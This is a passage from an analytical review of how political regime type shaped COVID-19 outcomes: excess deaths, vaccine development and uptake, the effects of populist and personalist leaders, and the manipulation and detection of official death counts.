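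Li's analysis of the government's annual population surveys shows how much estimates of excess deaths can depend on the baseline. Deaths in the year from November 2022 were nearly 2 million above the number expected from the 2021 pattern, but 9 percent below the number expected from the 2015–19 pattern. In the same surveys, deaths in 2021 were 30 percent below the 2015–19 pattern, which is hard to believe. The surveys probably missed many deaths, so they are a poor guide to the total.

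The death toll was probably around a million or more, though the evidence does not rule out a lower number. Even the lowest independent estimate is almost nine times the official count.

### How the end date changes the verdict

By early December 2022, China had reported about 5,200 COVID-19 deaths, or 0.4 per 100,000 people. The United States had reported about 1.08 million, or 325 per 100,000, roughly 800 times the Chinese rate. By the end of the global emergency in May 2023, the American toll was about 1.13 million, or 340 per 100,000. That rate was about two and a half times Xiao and colleagues' estimate of 133 per 100,000 for China's reopening, and nearly seven times Huang and colleagues' estimate.

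China still had a much lower death rate than the United States. Even the top of Xiao and colleagues' interval, about 314 deaths per 100,000, is below the official American figure, which is itself lower than the country's excess mortality. The Chinese estimates leave out any deaths from later waves in 2023. But China's reopening was much deadlier than the American Omicron wave, in which Cai and colleagues count 57 reported deaths per 100,000 over four months.

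Defenders of zero-COVID argue that it delayed mass infection until people had vaccines and the virus had become less deadly. At the American death rate, China would have lost about 4.8 million people, nearly 3 million more than Xiao and colleagues estimate it did. The comparison is rough because China had a somewhat younger population but far fewer intensive care beds per person.

Huang and colleagues estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal between January 2020 and November 2022, or about 767,000 lives saved after subtracting the excess deaths that followed. The 1.48 million figure is doubtful because it relies on searches for funerals. Lockdowns restricted funerals, so searches may have fallen even if deaths did not. The figure also compares China with a normal year, when the more relevant comparison is with an epidemic that China had failed to contain.

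The case for delay is very strong for 2020 and much of 2021, before vaccines had reached most people. It is weaker for 2022, when China vaccinated more of its elderly but far fewer than it could have. If Cai and colleagues' estimate of a 61 percent reduction in deaths applied to the actual wave, full vaccination of older people would have prevented about 1.1 million of the deaths that Xiao and colleagues estimate. The true number is probably lower, because coverage had improved since March.

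The cutoff date also matters for research on regime type. Landman and Smallman-Raynor's data on reported deaths stop in June 2022, and Boyd and colleagues' comparison of elimination strategies stops at the end of 2021. Both include China's years of containment but none of the deaths from its reopening.

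## Vaccine development and rollout under different regimes

By the end of 2021 China had given more vaccine doses than any other country, yet when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy a year later, millions of its oldest people still had not had a booster. A vaccination campaign can fail at invention, testing, production or uptake. Autocracies invented vaccines about as quickly as democracies but were worse at proving that the vaccines worked. Production and uptake did not differ consistently between the two.

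### Invention and funding

The American company Moderna and the German company BioNTech, which worked with Pfizer, used messenger RNA (mRNA) in their vaccines. The mRNA causes the body's cells to make the spike protein on the virus's surface, which trains the immune system to recognize it. No regulator had licensed an mRNA drug or vaccine for people before the pandemic, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after the virus's genome became public. CanSino, a Chinese company working with a military research institute, began its first human trial the same day.

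Most other developers chose better-tested methods. Oxford University, with AstraZeneca, and Russia's state-run Gamaleya institute used modified adenoviruses to carry the gene for the spike protein. Sinovac, a private Chinese company, and Sinopharm, a state-owned one, used killed coronavirus. Cuba's state institutes used part of the spike protein itself. According to *Application of Traditional Vaccine Development Strategies to SARS-CoV-2*, Cuban officials decided in March 2020 to develop their own vaccines, partly because they feared that the American embargo would keep them from buying any. Cuba had spent decades building a state biotechnology industry, while many richer democracies had no vaccine industry and had to import vaccines.

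The American government's main contribution was money. Operation Warp Speed, which it launched in May 2020, committed more than $10 billion and paid companies to make doses while trials were still running. Companies normally wait for the results, because a failed trial can make a new production line worthless. Starting production early saved months without shortening the trials. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and an initial order worth $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no American research money, but it had a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses if its vaccine won authorization, and Germany gave its partner BioNTech up to €375 million.

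### Approval and proof

Russia saved time by approving its vaccine before running a phase 3 trial, the large comparison with a placebo that shows whether a vaccine prevents disease. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, when its developer, Gamaleya, had tested it on 76 people. The phase 3 trial began on 7 September, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*.

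China authorized emergency use of the Sinovac and Sinopharm vaccines in July 2020, around the time their phase 3 trials started. By November nearly a million people had received Sinopharm's vaccines, according to the company. Both companies had to run their trials abroad, in countries such as Brazil, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, because China had too few infections left to reveal a difference between vaccine and placebo.

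President Trump also wanted a vaccine quickly, before the November 2020 election. In October, however, the Food and Drug Administration told companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, which delayed any authorization until after the election. Nine drug companies had already pledged not to seek approval without phase 3 data. In Russia, the health ministry both oversaw the Gamaleya institute and registered its vaccine, so no independent body could delay the registration.

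| Vaccine | Type | First authorization | Phase 3 trial at that point | Reported efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | UK, 2 December 2020 | Main results available | 95% |
| Moderna | mRNA | US, 18 December 2020 | Main results available | 94.1% |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | UK, 30 December 2020 | Interim results published | 70.4% |
| Sputnik V | Adenovirus | Russia, 11 August 2020 | Not started | 91.6% |
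| Sinopharm (Beijing) | Killed virus | China, July 2020 | Just starting | 78.1% |
| CoronaVac (Sinovac) | Killed virus | China, July 2020 | Just starting | 50.7% in Brazil, 83.5% in Turkey |
| Abdala | Protein | Cuba, 9 July 2021 | Efficacy announced | 92.3% |
| Soberana 02 | Protein | Cuba, August 2021 | Efficacy announced | 71%, or 92.4% with a Soberana Plus booster |

The Cuban dates make the process look slightly better than it was. Abdala's phase 3 trial began only in late March 2021, according to *Variants of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) and Vaccine Effectiveness*, and in May Cuba started vaccinating the general public in Havana, before the trial's results had been reported.

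### The dispute over Sputnik V

On 9 November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, based on 94 cases. Two days later Sputnik V's developers claimed 92 percent effectiveness, based on 20 cases. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* describes widespread skepticism about the Russian announcement, partly because nobody had published the trial's protocol.

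*The Lancet* published fuller interim results in February 2021. Of 14,964 vaccinated people, 16 caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of the 4,902 who received a placebo, according to *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in risk:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with vaccine ÷ risk with placebo)

Here the risks are 0.11 and 1.26 percent, which gives an efficacy of about 92 percent.

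The arithmetic is sound, but critics doubted the data behind it. Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021), in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V*, objected that the developers had changed the main outcome during the trial. They had first planned to count cases after the first dose, then switched to counting only those after the second without publicly explaining why. The developers would release data only after the trial had ended, and only with the approval of several parties, including a "security department". One chart also showed more vaccinated participants on day 20 than on day 10, an error the developers corrected without explanation. Vlassov (2021), in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*, wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the many scientists who had asked for the raw data had received a response.

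The results were also suspiciously uniform. Reported efficacy in five age groups ranged only from 90.0 to 92.7 percent. The 16 cases among the vaccinated averaged about three per group, so one extra case would have lowered a typical group's efficacy from 92 to about 89 percent. Chemistry World reported an analysis led by Kyle Sheldrick of the University of New South Wales, which found that such uniformity would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

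Gamaleya replied that its reporting met regulatory standards, that *The Lancet* had received the amended protocol, and that 51 countries had registered the vaccine. Those registrations are weak evidence that the vaccine worked, because the countries that approved Sputnik V, eventually more than 70, relied on the disputed trial, according to Health Policy Watch. Better evidence comes from Hungary, which used several vaccines and found that Sputnik V protected against death about as well as the mRNA vaccines did. The vaccine probably worked, even if the published efficacy figure is unreliable. But neither the European Medicines Agency nor the WHO approved it during the pandemic, so Russia probably lost customers for a useful vaccine because of its secrecy.

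### Comparing vaccines fairly

Efficacy figures from different trials cannot be ranked, even when nobody disputes the data. CoronaVac's two results in the table differ by 33 percentage points. The Brazilian trial enrolled health workers who treated COVID-19 patients and included very mild cases. The Turkish trial enrolled adults under 60 and recorded only 41 cases.

Trials of the same vaccine can report very different efficacy depending on what they count as a case. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90 percent of moderate illness but only 40 percent of very mild illness. A trial that counts only moderate illness will report an efficacy of 90 percent, while one that counts both will report 65 percent if half of the placebo group's cases are very mild.

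Differences in dosing and trial dates also make efficacy figures harder to compare. AstraZeneca's 70.4 percent efficacy figure combines results from trials with different designs. Efficacy was 62 percent among people who received two full doses and 90 percent among those who received a half dose first because of a measurement error. Pfizer finished its main analysis in November 2020, before the more transmissible variants had spread widely, while Cuba tested Abdala in the spring of 2021.

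A comparison within one population avoids most of these problems. Hong Kong offered both Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine and CoronaVac, and few residents had caught the virus before Omicron arrived. In *Vaccine effectiveness of one, two, and three doses of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac*, McMenamin and colleagues (2022) found that among people aged 60 and over, two doses were 89.3 percent effective against severe or fatal disease for Pfizer-BioNTech and 69.9 percent for CoronaVac. Three doses of either vaccine were about 98 percent effective.

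*Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac vaccinations against mortality and severe complications*, also from Hong Kong, breaks down protection against death by age and dose.

| Age | Doses | Pfizer-BioNTech | CoronaVac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 1 | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| 65 and over | 2 | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| 65 and over | 3 | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| 18–50 | 1 | 89.9% | 37.8% |
| 18–50 | 2 | 86.6% | 82.7% |
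| 18–50 | 3 | 86.6% | 93.1% |

In Hong Kong, older people who had received two doses of CoronaVac had about 25 percent of an unvaccinated person's risk of death, compared with 9 percent for two doses of Pfizer-BioNTech. A third dose reduced these to 4.5 and 2 percent. The figures for younger adults are very uncertain because few of them died. These figures may somewhat overstate how well both vaccines worked, because many of the frailest people in the city's care homes were unvaccinated. Even so, the missing third doses probably did more harm in mainland China than the choice of vaccine.

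### Why China did not approve a foreign mRNA vaccine

Fosun Pharma, a Shanghai company, acquired the mainland Chinese rights to BioNTech's vaccine in March 2020 and said in mid-2021 that expert reviewers had finished assessing it. The Chinese government never approved the vaccine for general use and never fully explained why. In late 2022 it agreed to allow the vaccine only for foreigners living in China.

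China most likely did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for general use because the government wanted to protect its own industry and prestige. It used Chinese vaccines as a tool of diplomacy, and state media had questioned the safety of mRNA. Moderna reportedly refused to hand over its technology as a condition of access to the Chinese market. Zero-COVID also made approval seem less urgent. China approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, after the wave of infections that followed reopening.

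Democracies can protect domestic producers too. Pfizer withdrew its application in India in February 2021 after the regulator asked for a local trial, and India mostly used vaccines made in the country. But Indian newspapers and opposition parties could attack the government over vaccine shortages that spring, while nobody in China could campaign in the same way for BioNTech's vaccine. The Indian government soon relaxed its rule on local trials.

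### Who shared vaccines

Governments of every kind supplied their own people first. The United States kept almost all of its early output at home, using purchase contracts and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government claim priority over supplies. The European Union exported many doses but began requiring export permits in January 2021, and Italy soon blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. India had sent about 66 million doses abroad when the Delta wave began. It halted exports in the spring of 2021 and resumed them only in the autumn.

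China had few infections in 2021, which left it freer to export vaccines. Its government claimed to have supplied more than 2 billion doses to other countries by the end of the year, most of them sold rather than donated. Russia promised more doses of Sputnik V than it could make. The vaccine's two doses use different adenoviruses, and a shortage of the second left many people in Argentina waiting months for it. *Cross-country evidence on the role of national governance in boosting COVID-19 vaccination* found that Sputnik V tended to go to countries with poorer governance and Pfizer's vaccine to better-governed ones.

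India's export halt badly hurt COVAX, the international program that bought vaccines for poorer countries, because the program depended on an Indian manufacturer. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but did not ship its billionth until January 2022. By early December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries had completed their first course, compared with 3.6 percent in low-income ones (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). The governments that bought up the early supply were mostly rich democracies. Sen's argument that elections make leaders protect their citizens may well apply here, but that incentive did not extend to foreigners waiting for a dose, who could not vote in those elections.

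### Who accepted them

*How education and GDP drive the COVID-19 vaccination campaign* compared how many days countries took to reach various levels of vaccination coverage, adjusting for factors such as schooling and new cases. Full democracies reached 10 percent coverage about 21 days before authoritarian countries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 20 and 30 percent. Hybrid regimes reached 10 percent sooner than full democracies, about 35 days before authoritarian countries, so speed did not rise steadily with democracy. Each extra year of average schooling was associated with reaching 10 percent about a week earlier.

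More democratic countries also tended to reach higher vaccination coverage. *Correlation of geopolitics, education, democracy with COVID-19 vaccination rate* reports correlations between coverage and the Democracy Index of 0.45 for first doses and 0.53 for boosters. Those correlations do not adjust for wealth, and the Democracy Index partly measures how well a government functions. Governance studies link higher coverage to that competence, particularly government effectiveness and political stability. By the end of 2021, the democracies Portugal and Chile and the autocracies Cuba and the United Arab Emirates had all fully vaccinated more than four-fifths of their people.

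Russia began offering free doses early, but most people at first refused them. In early 2021 the Levada Center, an independent pollster, found that about six in ten Russians were unwilling to take Sputnik V. That October, when the government was reporting 1,000 deaths a day, only about a third of the population was fully vaccinated. Many Russians already distrusted the state, which gave them a specific reason to doubt the vaccine by approving it before its main trial.

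The Chinese authorities evidently found it easier to enforce lockdowns than vaccination. They locked down Shanghai for two months but never forced older citizens to get vaccinated. They had put working-age adults first because the trials had included few older people, and doctors often told patients with chronic illnesses to wait. In July 2022 Beijing's city government announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter places such as cinemas and gyms, but it dropped the plan within two days after a public outcry.

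In the United States, Republicans refused vaccination more often than Democrats, and some politicians encouraged refusal. By October 2021, about 90 percent of Democrats but only about 60 percent of Republicans told KFF, a health policy organization, that they had received a dose. Among registered voters in Ohio and Florida, excess death rates for the two parties were similar before all adults could get vaccinated, but afterwards the Republican rate was 43 percent higher. The United States did the most to pay for the mRNA vaccines but lost much of their benefit to a political dispute. Sen's theory leaves out this risk of open party competition.

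### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ widely. Watson and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021 using reported deaths, or 19.8 million using excess mortality. HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025) reports that John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million deaths prevented worldwide up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 1.1 million of those were prevented before Omicron, roughly a thirteenth of Watson and colleagues' lower estimate for about the same period.

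Ioannidis and colleagues multiply four quantities for each age group:

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share who would otherwise have caught the virus × death rate if infected × vaccine effectiveness

Suppose that 3 percent of older people die if infected and that a vaccine is 75 percent effective. Vaccinating a million older people then prevents 4,500 deaths if a fifth of them would otherwise have caught the virus, and 18,000 if four-fifths would have. Ioannidis and colleagues assume a fifth for the period before Omicron. Watson and colleagues don't fix the share, but assume that people would have mixed as much in 2021 without vaccines as they did with them, which produces a huge epidemic in their model.

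That assumption is unrealistic, as Watson and colleagues partly acknowledge, because governments would have kept restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home. About a fifth of their estimate is people whom vaccination protected indirectly by slowing the virus's spread, and the simpler formula leaves them out. Ioannidis and colleagues also assume lower death rates and less effective vaccines.

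The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with regional research. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, more than Ioannidis and colleagues estimate for the whole world before Omicron. Other researchers estimate that vaccines saved about 1.6 million lives in Europe by March 2023 and 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Those two regional figures together exceed 2.5 million, without counting the United States, India or China. These numbers also come from models, but the true total is probably well above 2.5 million and below 19.8 million.

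Watson and colleagues also estimated how many people died because vaccine supply was unequal. If every country had fully vaccinated 40 percent of its eligible population by the end of 2021, as the WHO intended, about 600,000 more people would have survived. In low-income countries, reaching that target would have more than doubled the number of lives saved. These estimates are probably too high as well, since they come from the same model.

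## Populist and personalist leaders

Some of the leaders who dismissed the coronavirus most openly had won free elections, while others had not faced one in decades. President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil called it a little flu, but an independent Supreme Court and powerful state governors limited his power, and voters removed him in 2022. Alexander Lukashenko, who called the pandemic hysteria, had ruled Belarus since 1994 without any such limits.

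Researchers describe leaders like these as populist, personalist or both. Populism is a style of claiming power, while personalist rule is a way of structuring it. Most comparative studies follow the political scientist Cas Mudde, who defines populism as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, a 2026 preprint, defines a personalist autocracy as a regime in which one ruler's authority outweighs institutions, laws and the rest of the elite. Bolsonaro was a populist but not a personalist ruler, because courts and governors could overrule him. John Magufuli, Tanzania's president until 2021, had many features of both.

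### Populist governments and excess deaths

In *Are Populist Leaders Creating the Conditions for the Spread of COVID-19?* (July 2020), McKee, Gugushvili and colleagues counted the United States, Brazil, Russia, India and the United Kingdom among the worst performers and noted that populists had risen to power in all of them. But they focused on the countries with the most cases, so they left out any populist who had contained the virus.

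In *Populism and COVID-19*, Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by choosing countries first. They followed 42 countries week by week through 2020, consisting of the OECD members plus Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They coded a government as populist if an expert list classed a governing party as populist or an earlier study classed the leader as populist. Eleven countries qualified: Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Slovakia (from March 2020), Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

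Deaths averaged 17.6 percent above normal under populist governments and 8.2 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for the week and the world region, the gap was 8.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 13. Controlling instead for factors such as income, age and health spending reduced the gap to 7.4 points. That last estimate is less precise than it looks, because it counts each week in the same country as separate evidence.

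The gap is based on only ten populist countries, because there were no death data for India and Turkey's covered only Istanbul. Four of the ten, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, are close neighbors that had severe outbreaks in the same autumn. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* compares 40 industrialized countries over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. Deaths rose most, by at least 20 percent, in the United States, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Poland, all on the populist list. But deaths also rose by 15 to 20 percent in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Lithuania, none of which are on the list.

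Bayerlein and colleagues propose two reasons populists would do worse. Populist governments prefer quick fixes to demanding long-term measures, and their attacks on experts make citizens less willing to take precautions. In their formal model, a government and its citizens each become more cautious until the burden of further caution would outweigh the benefit. They assume that populist governments gain less from containment and that anti-scientific messages make caution more burdensome for citizens, so the model predicts a worse epidemic under populists.

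The evidence for both channels is weaker than the evidence for the mortality gap. On the Oxford tracker's index of containment and health measures, populist governments actually scored *higher* on average. Bayerlein and colleagues argued that some of those measures served to consolidate power rather than protect health, and corrected for this with V-Dem's index of pandemic violations of democratic standards:

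adjusted response = containment and health score − violations score

The measure subtracts a government's score for violations from its score for containment, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Populist governments averaged 37.6 and the others 44.4. But a government can do more to keep people apart and still get a lower result. One that scores 60 for containment and 25 for violations gets 35, while one that scores 45 and 5 gets 40.

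The measure of citizens' behavior has a similar flaw. Google's data showed hardly any difference in how much people moved about, so Bayerlein and colleagues multiplied movement by the share of virus tests that came back positive. If movement is the same in two countries but 5 percent of tests are positive in one and 20 percent in the other, the second scores four times as high. The measure therefore partly reflects how bad the outbreak already was, which helps explain why it predicts deaths. Bayerlein and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and describe their results as correlations rather than proof of cause.

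### Populists who took the virus seriously

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, counted 12 of 17 populist governments as taking the crisis seriously (cited in Burni 2021). Burni divides populist responses into denial, a focus on law and order, and power grabs.

The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, acted earlier than most European leaders. His government ordered everyone to cover their nose and mouth in public from 19 March 2020, and the country had only about 350 COVID-19 deaths by the end of June. In late August his health minister announced that masks would be required indoors again, but the government dropped most of the plan after Babiš objected, weeks before regional elections. By the end of the year more than 11,000 people had died. Babiš later admitted that relaxing restrictions over the summer had been a mistake. Unlike his first response, the second fits the theory well, although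 many leaders who were not populists also relaxed restrictions too far that summer.

Israel under Benjamin Netanyahu required all arrivals to quarantine from early March 2020, and by the end of March 2021 had fully vaccinated about half its population, far ahead of nearly every other country. President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador went to the opposite extreme from Bolsonaro. His security forces held thousands of people in quarantine centers, some for breaking the stay-at-home order. When the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not detain people this way without a law, he said he would not obey.

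Strict responses also did not guarantee few deaths. Peru's president Martín Vizcarra, not usually considered a populist, ordered a national lockdown in mid-March 2020. According to *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, Peru had an estimated 946 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2022, compared with 266 in India. Many Peruvians worked informally and could not afford to stay at home.

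Populist-led democracies also do not explain why autocracies reported fewer deaths than democracies up to September 2020, according to research described on Transforming Society, the blog of a British academic publisher.

### How Bolsonaro's words changed behavior

A study within one country can isolate the effect of a leader's words much better than a comparison between countries. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) uses location data from about 60 million phones in Brazil to measure the share that stayed within 450 meters of home each day. It has usable data for 3,975 of the country's 5,571 municipalities between February and mid-April 2020.

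They looked for changes after two events. On 15 March Bolsonaro joined a street demonstration, took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On the evening of 24 March he attacked local restrictions in an address that every television and radio station had to broadcast. Newspaper front pages, Google searches and Twitter activity indicate that these two events attracted more attention than anything else he did against distancing in that period.

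Ajzenman and colleagues counted a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the first-round vote in 2018 was above the median for its state. Brazil's governors set most distancing rules, so comparing municipalities within a state helps separate the effect of Bolsonaro's words from the effect of the rules. The model also controls for fixed differences between municipalities and daily changes common to all of them, and allows for different daily patterns in poor and rural places.

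Before the events, distancing moved in parallel in the two groups of municipalities. Afterwards it fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the pro-government municipalities relative to the others, and the effect lasted at least a week. In-person card spending also rose there, but online spending did not. Bolsonaro's other official broadcasts, which did not attack distancing, had no such effect. Ajzenman said in the American Economic Association's *Political leadership and anti-scientific messaging* (2023) that some Brazilians were going out "as if it was some sort of a political statement".

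This is good evidence that the president's behavior mattered, but the effect was small. About 53 percent of phones stayed near home in early April, so a drop of 1.1 points is about a fiftieth of that share. The method also measures only the difference between the two groups, which may have arisen because supporters went out more, opponents stayed in more to spite him, or both. If his words made everyone less careful, the estimate misses the effect common to both groups.

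Even small changes in behavior can add up in an epidemic. Ajzenman and colleagues built a model in which only Bolsonaro's supporters come to fear infection less, and fitted it to the phone data. In the model, ten days after an event like the March demonstration, Brazil had 9.2 percent more new cases than it would have had without the event. Their direct evidence on cases is much weaker, because testing was scarce and 95 percent of their daily municipal counts were zero.

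Later research links the Bolsonaro vote to COVID-19 deaths. *Populism and health* (Fernandes and Fernandes, 2022) found more cases and deaths during 2020 in municipalities where Bolsonaro had done well. The vote for the traditional right did not predict either. Bolsonaro's vote also did not predict severe respiratory disease before the pandemic, which makes it less likely that his strongholds were simply less healthy. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in peaks of excess deaths, which do not depend on testing. But the reasons people voted for Bolsonaro, such as their work or religion, may also have affected their exposure to the virus, and municipal data cannot show whether the people who died were his supporters.

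### What Brazil's courts and governors could do

Bolsonaro could not impose his view on the whole country. In March 2020 a Supreme Court justice barred the federal government from running a publicity campaign with the slogan "Brazil cannot stop". On 15 April the full court ruled that states and municipalities could set their own health restrictions. Every state government adopted some form of distancing. When the health ministry stopped publishing cumulative case and death totals in June, another justice ordered it to resume.

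Congress and the governors also acted where the president would not. The government proposed emergency payments of 200 reais a month for informal workers, and Congress pushed that up to 600. São Paulo's governor, João Doria, arranged for a state institute to test and produce Sinovac's vaccine. In October 2020 Bolsonaro canceled his health minister's plan to buy it. The federal government agreed to buy the vaccine only in January 2021, and Sinovac's shots made up most of Brazil's early doses.

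These institutions were much better at stopping Bolsonaro from blocking others than at making him act. He fired his health minister the day after the court's April ruling, and the next minister resigned within a month. His government let an offer of 70 million Pfizer doses lapse in August 2020 and did not sign a contract until the following March. A Senate inquiry recommended criminal charges against him in October 2021, after more than 600,000 Brazilians had died of COVID-19. Congress received more than a hundred impeachment requests but never put him on trial.

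Brazil's governors could close shops, but they could not run a national testing program or stop the president from addressing the nation. Ajzenman and colleagues measured a fall in distancing while state restrictions were in force. Brazil would probably have done worse without its governors and courts, but nobody knows how many lives they saved.

In the United States, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February 2020 that the virus was deadlier than flu, while playing it down in public. More than 40 states had nonetheless ordered people to stay at home by early April. Checks on executive power could also hinder officials who were trying to protect public health. In May 2020, Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, and bars reopened that night.

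Mexico had similar institutions on paper, but they did less. In late March 2020, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador was still encouraging families to eat out. His coalition controlled both houses of Congress, so legislators had little reason to confront him. Some governors went further than he did, including Jalisco's, who made masks compulsory that April.

### Denial without opposition

In Belarus, Lukashenko recommended vodka and saunas, kept the soccer league playing and held a military parade in May 2020. The government never ordered a national lockdown and published implausibly low death figures. No governor or court could adopt a different policy, though many Belarusians took precautions on their own.

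Turkmenistan never officially confirmed a case of COVID-19. In July 2020 its health ministry advised people to wear masks, supposedly because of dust. But the government also restricted travel, closed restaurants and markets, and made vaccination compulsory for most adults in 2021. Its denial therefore affected what it told people more than what it did, and they had to follow health rules without being told what the rules were for.

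Tanzania shows most clearly how much a country's response can depend on one person. Magufuli's government stopped publishing case numbers at the end of April 2020. He claimed that a papaya and a goat had tested positive, declared that prayer had defeated the virus, and questioned vaccines. Tanzania held elections and had a long-established ruling party, so its government was not purely personalist, but neither the party nor parliament changed his policy. He died in March 2021, officially of a heart condition. His vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him, appointed an expert committee within weeks and was publicly vaccinated that July. The ruling party and constitution were the same, so the change of leader is the obvious explanation for the change in policy, although vaccines had also become easier to obtain by then.

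Vinjamuri (2020) argued in *Why Democracies Do Better at Surviving Pandemics* that a permanent leader cannot admit failure. Magufuli's government fits this account, but such a leader may also cling to a policy that is too strict, as Xi Jinping's personal stake in zero-COVID helped to show.

### The death rate in personalist autocracies

*Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional* gives a rare cross-country figure for personalist rule. Seven personalist autocracies had 229 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people over 2020 and 2021, compared with 160 in all other jurisdictions (p < 0.01). But the difference from the non-island average of 193 was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

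Excluding islands shrinks the gap from 69 deaths per 100,000 to 36, which weakens the first comparison. Islands averaged far fewer deaths, about 59 per 100,000, and personalist autocracies are rarely islands. Including Taiwan and New Zealand in the comparison group therefore makes any set of mainland countries look worse, whoever governs them. If personalist rule made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 36 about one time in seven.

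With only seven countries, that result cannot rule out a real effect either. A better test would compare personalist autocracies with other mainland autocracies of similar wealth, such as party-run ones. The existing comparison does not separate the effect of one-man rule from that of autocracy in general, or adjust for income.

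## False death counts and how they are detected

Before 18 August 2021, Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, call its figures clearly fabricated and suspect that the government hardly cared whether anyone noticed. Most false counts are harder to recognize, because poor record-keeping and deceit produce the same low numbers. Researchers have found more signs of manipulation in autocracies than in democracies, but the largest undercount of the pandemic was probably in India, a democracy.

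### How a count goes wrong

The most innocent cause of a false death count is weak registration. In many poor countries, people die at home without seeing a doctor, and some deaths are never registered. India also ran out of tests and hospital beds during the Delta wave in the spring of 2021. Its government had reported about 481,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year. In May 2022, the WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021, nearly ten times as many.

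India rejected the estimate, arguing that the WHO should not have relied on a model for a country with a working registration system and that the data for 17 states came partly from websites and news reports. Figures India released in 2025 weakened this defense. They show 7.6 million registered deaths in 2019, 8.1 million in 2020 and 10.2 million in 2021, so the two pandemic years had about 3 million more registered deaths than two years at the 2019 level. Improving registration accounts for some of the increase, and the registers do not confirm the WHO's figure, but they make the official toll very hard to believe.

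Indian institutions corrected some of the undercount. In June 2021 the state of Bihar raised its death toll from about 5,500 to 9,400 in a single day, after a court questioned its numbers.

A narrow definition of a COVID-19 death can lower the official toll even if no one invents a number. Some countries counted only people who had tested positive before they died, who died in a hospital, or who died within three or four weeks of a test. *Information Manipulation and Repression* (Sonin and Lamberova, 2022) compared 83 Russian regions and found that excess deaths in Russia were four to five times the official COVID-19 deaths. In some regions, including Tatarstan and Bashkortostan, they were 20 to 120 times as high. Doctors there were advised to attribute deaths to other conditions, such as pneumonia or thrombosis.

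Other Russian regions reported fewer deaths to the government's public coronavirus website than to Rosstat, the state statistics agency. In several of these, the website's figure differed from excess mortality by a constant factor, as if officials were applying a formula. Weak record-keeping alone would not produce this pattern. In Tula and a few other regions, however, all the sources closely agreed. According to *Encouraged to cheat*, federal incentives led regional authorities to report deaths less accurately in the first months of 2020.

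New York State also used a narrow definition, leaving residents who fell ill in a nursing home but died in a hospital out of its published count of nursing home deaths. In January 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the health department might have undercounted nursing home deaths by as much as half. The department released the missing hospital deaths the same day, which raised the count from about 8,700 to more than 12,000. An aide to Governor Andrew Cuomo later told legislators that the administration had withheld the figures because it feared how President Trump's Justice Department would use them.

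The state's overall toll already included these people, so New York had misreported where they fell ill rather than how many had died. This still mattered politically because in March 2020 the health department had told nursing homes not to turn patients away for having COVID-19. As in Bihar, officials corrected the number under pressure from another part of government.

Wuhan revised its own count on 17 April 2020, adding 1,290 deaths for a total of 3,869, a 50% increase. City officials explained that some patients had died at home, that overwhelmed hospitals had reported late or not at all, and that some hospitals were not connected to the reporting network. These reasons are plausible, and New York City had also raised its count three days earlier, by about 3,700 probable deaths. But nobody independent of the Chinese government could check Wuhan's new total. China later returned to a narrow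 count that left out deaths at home in the wave after it reopened.

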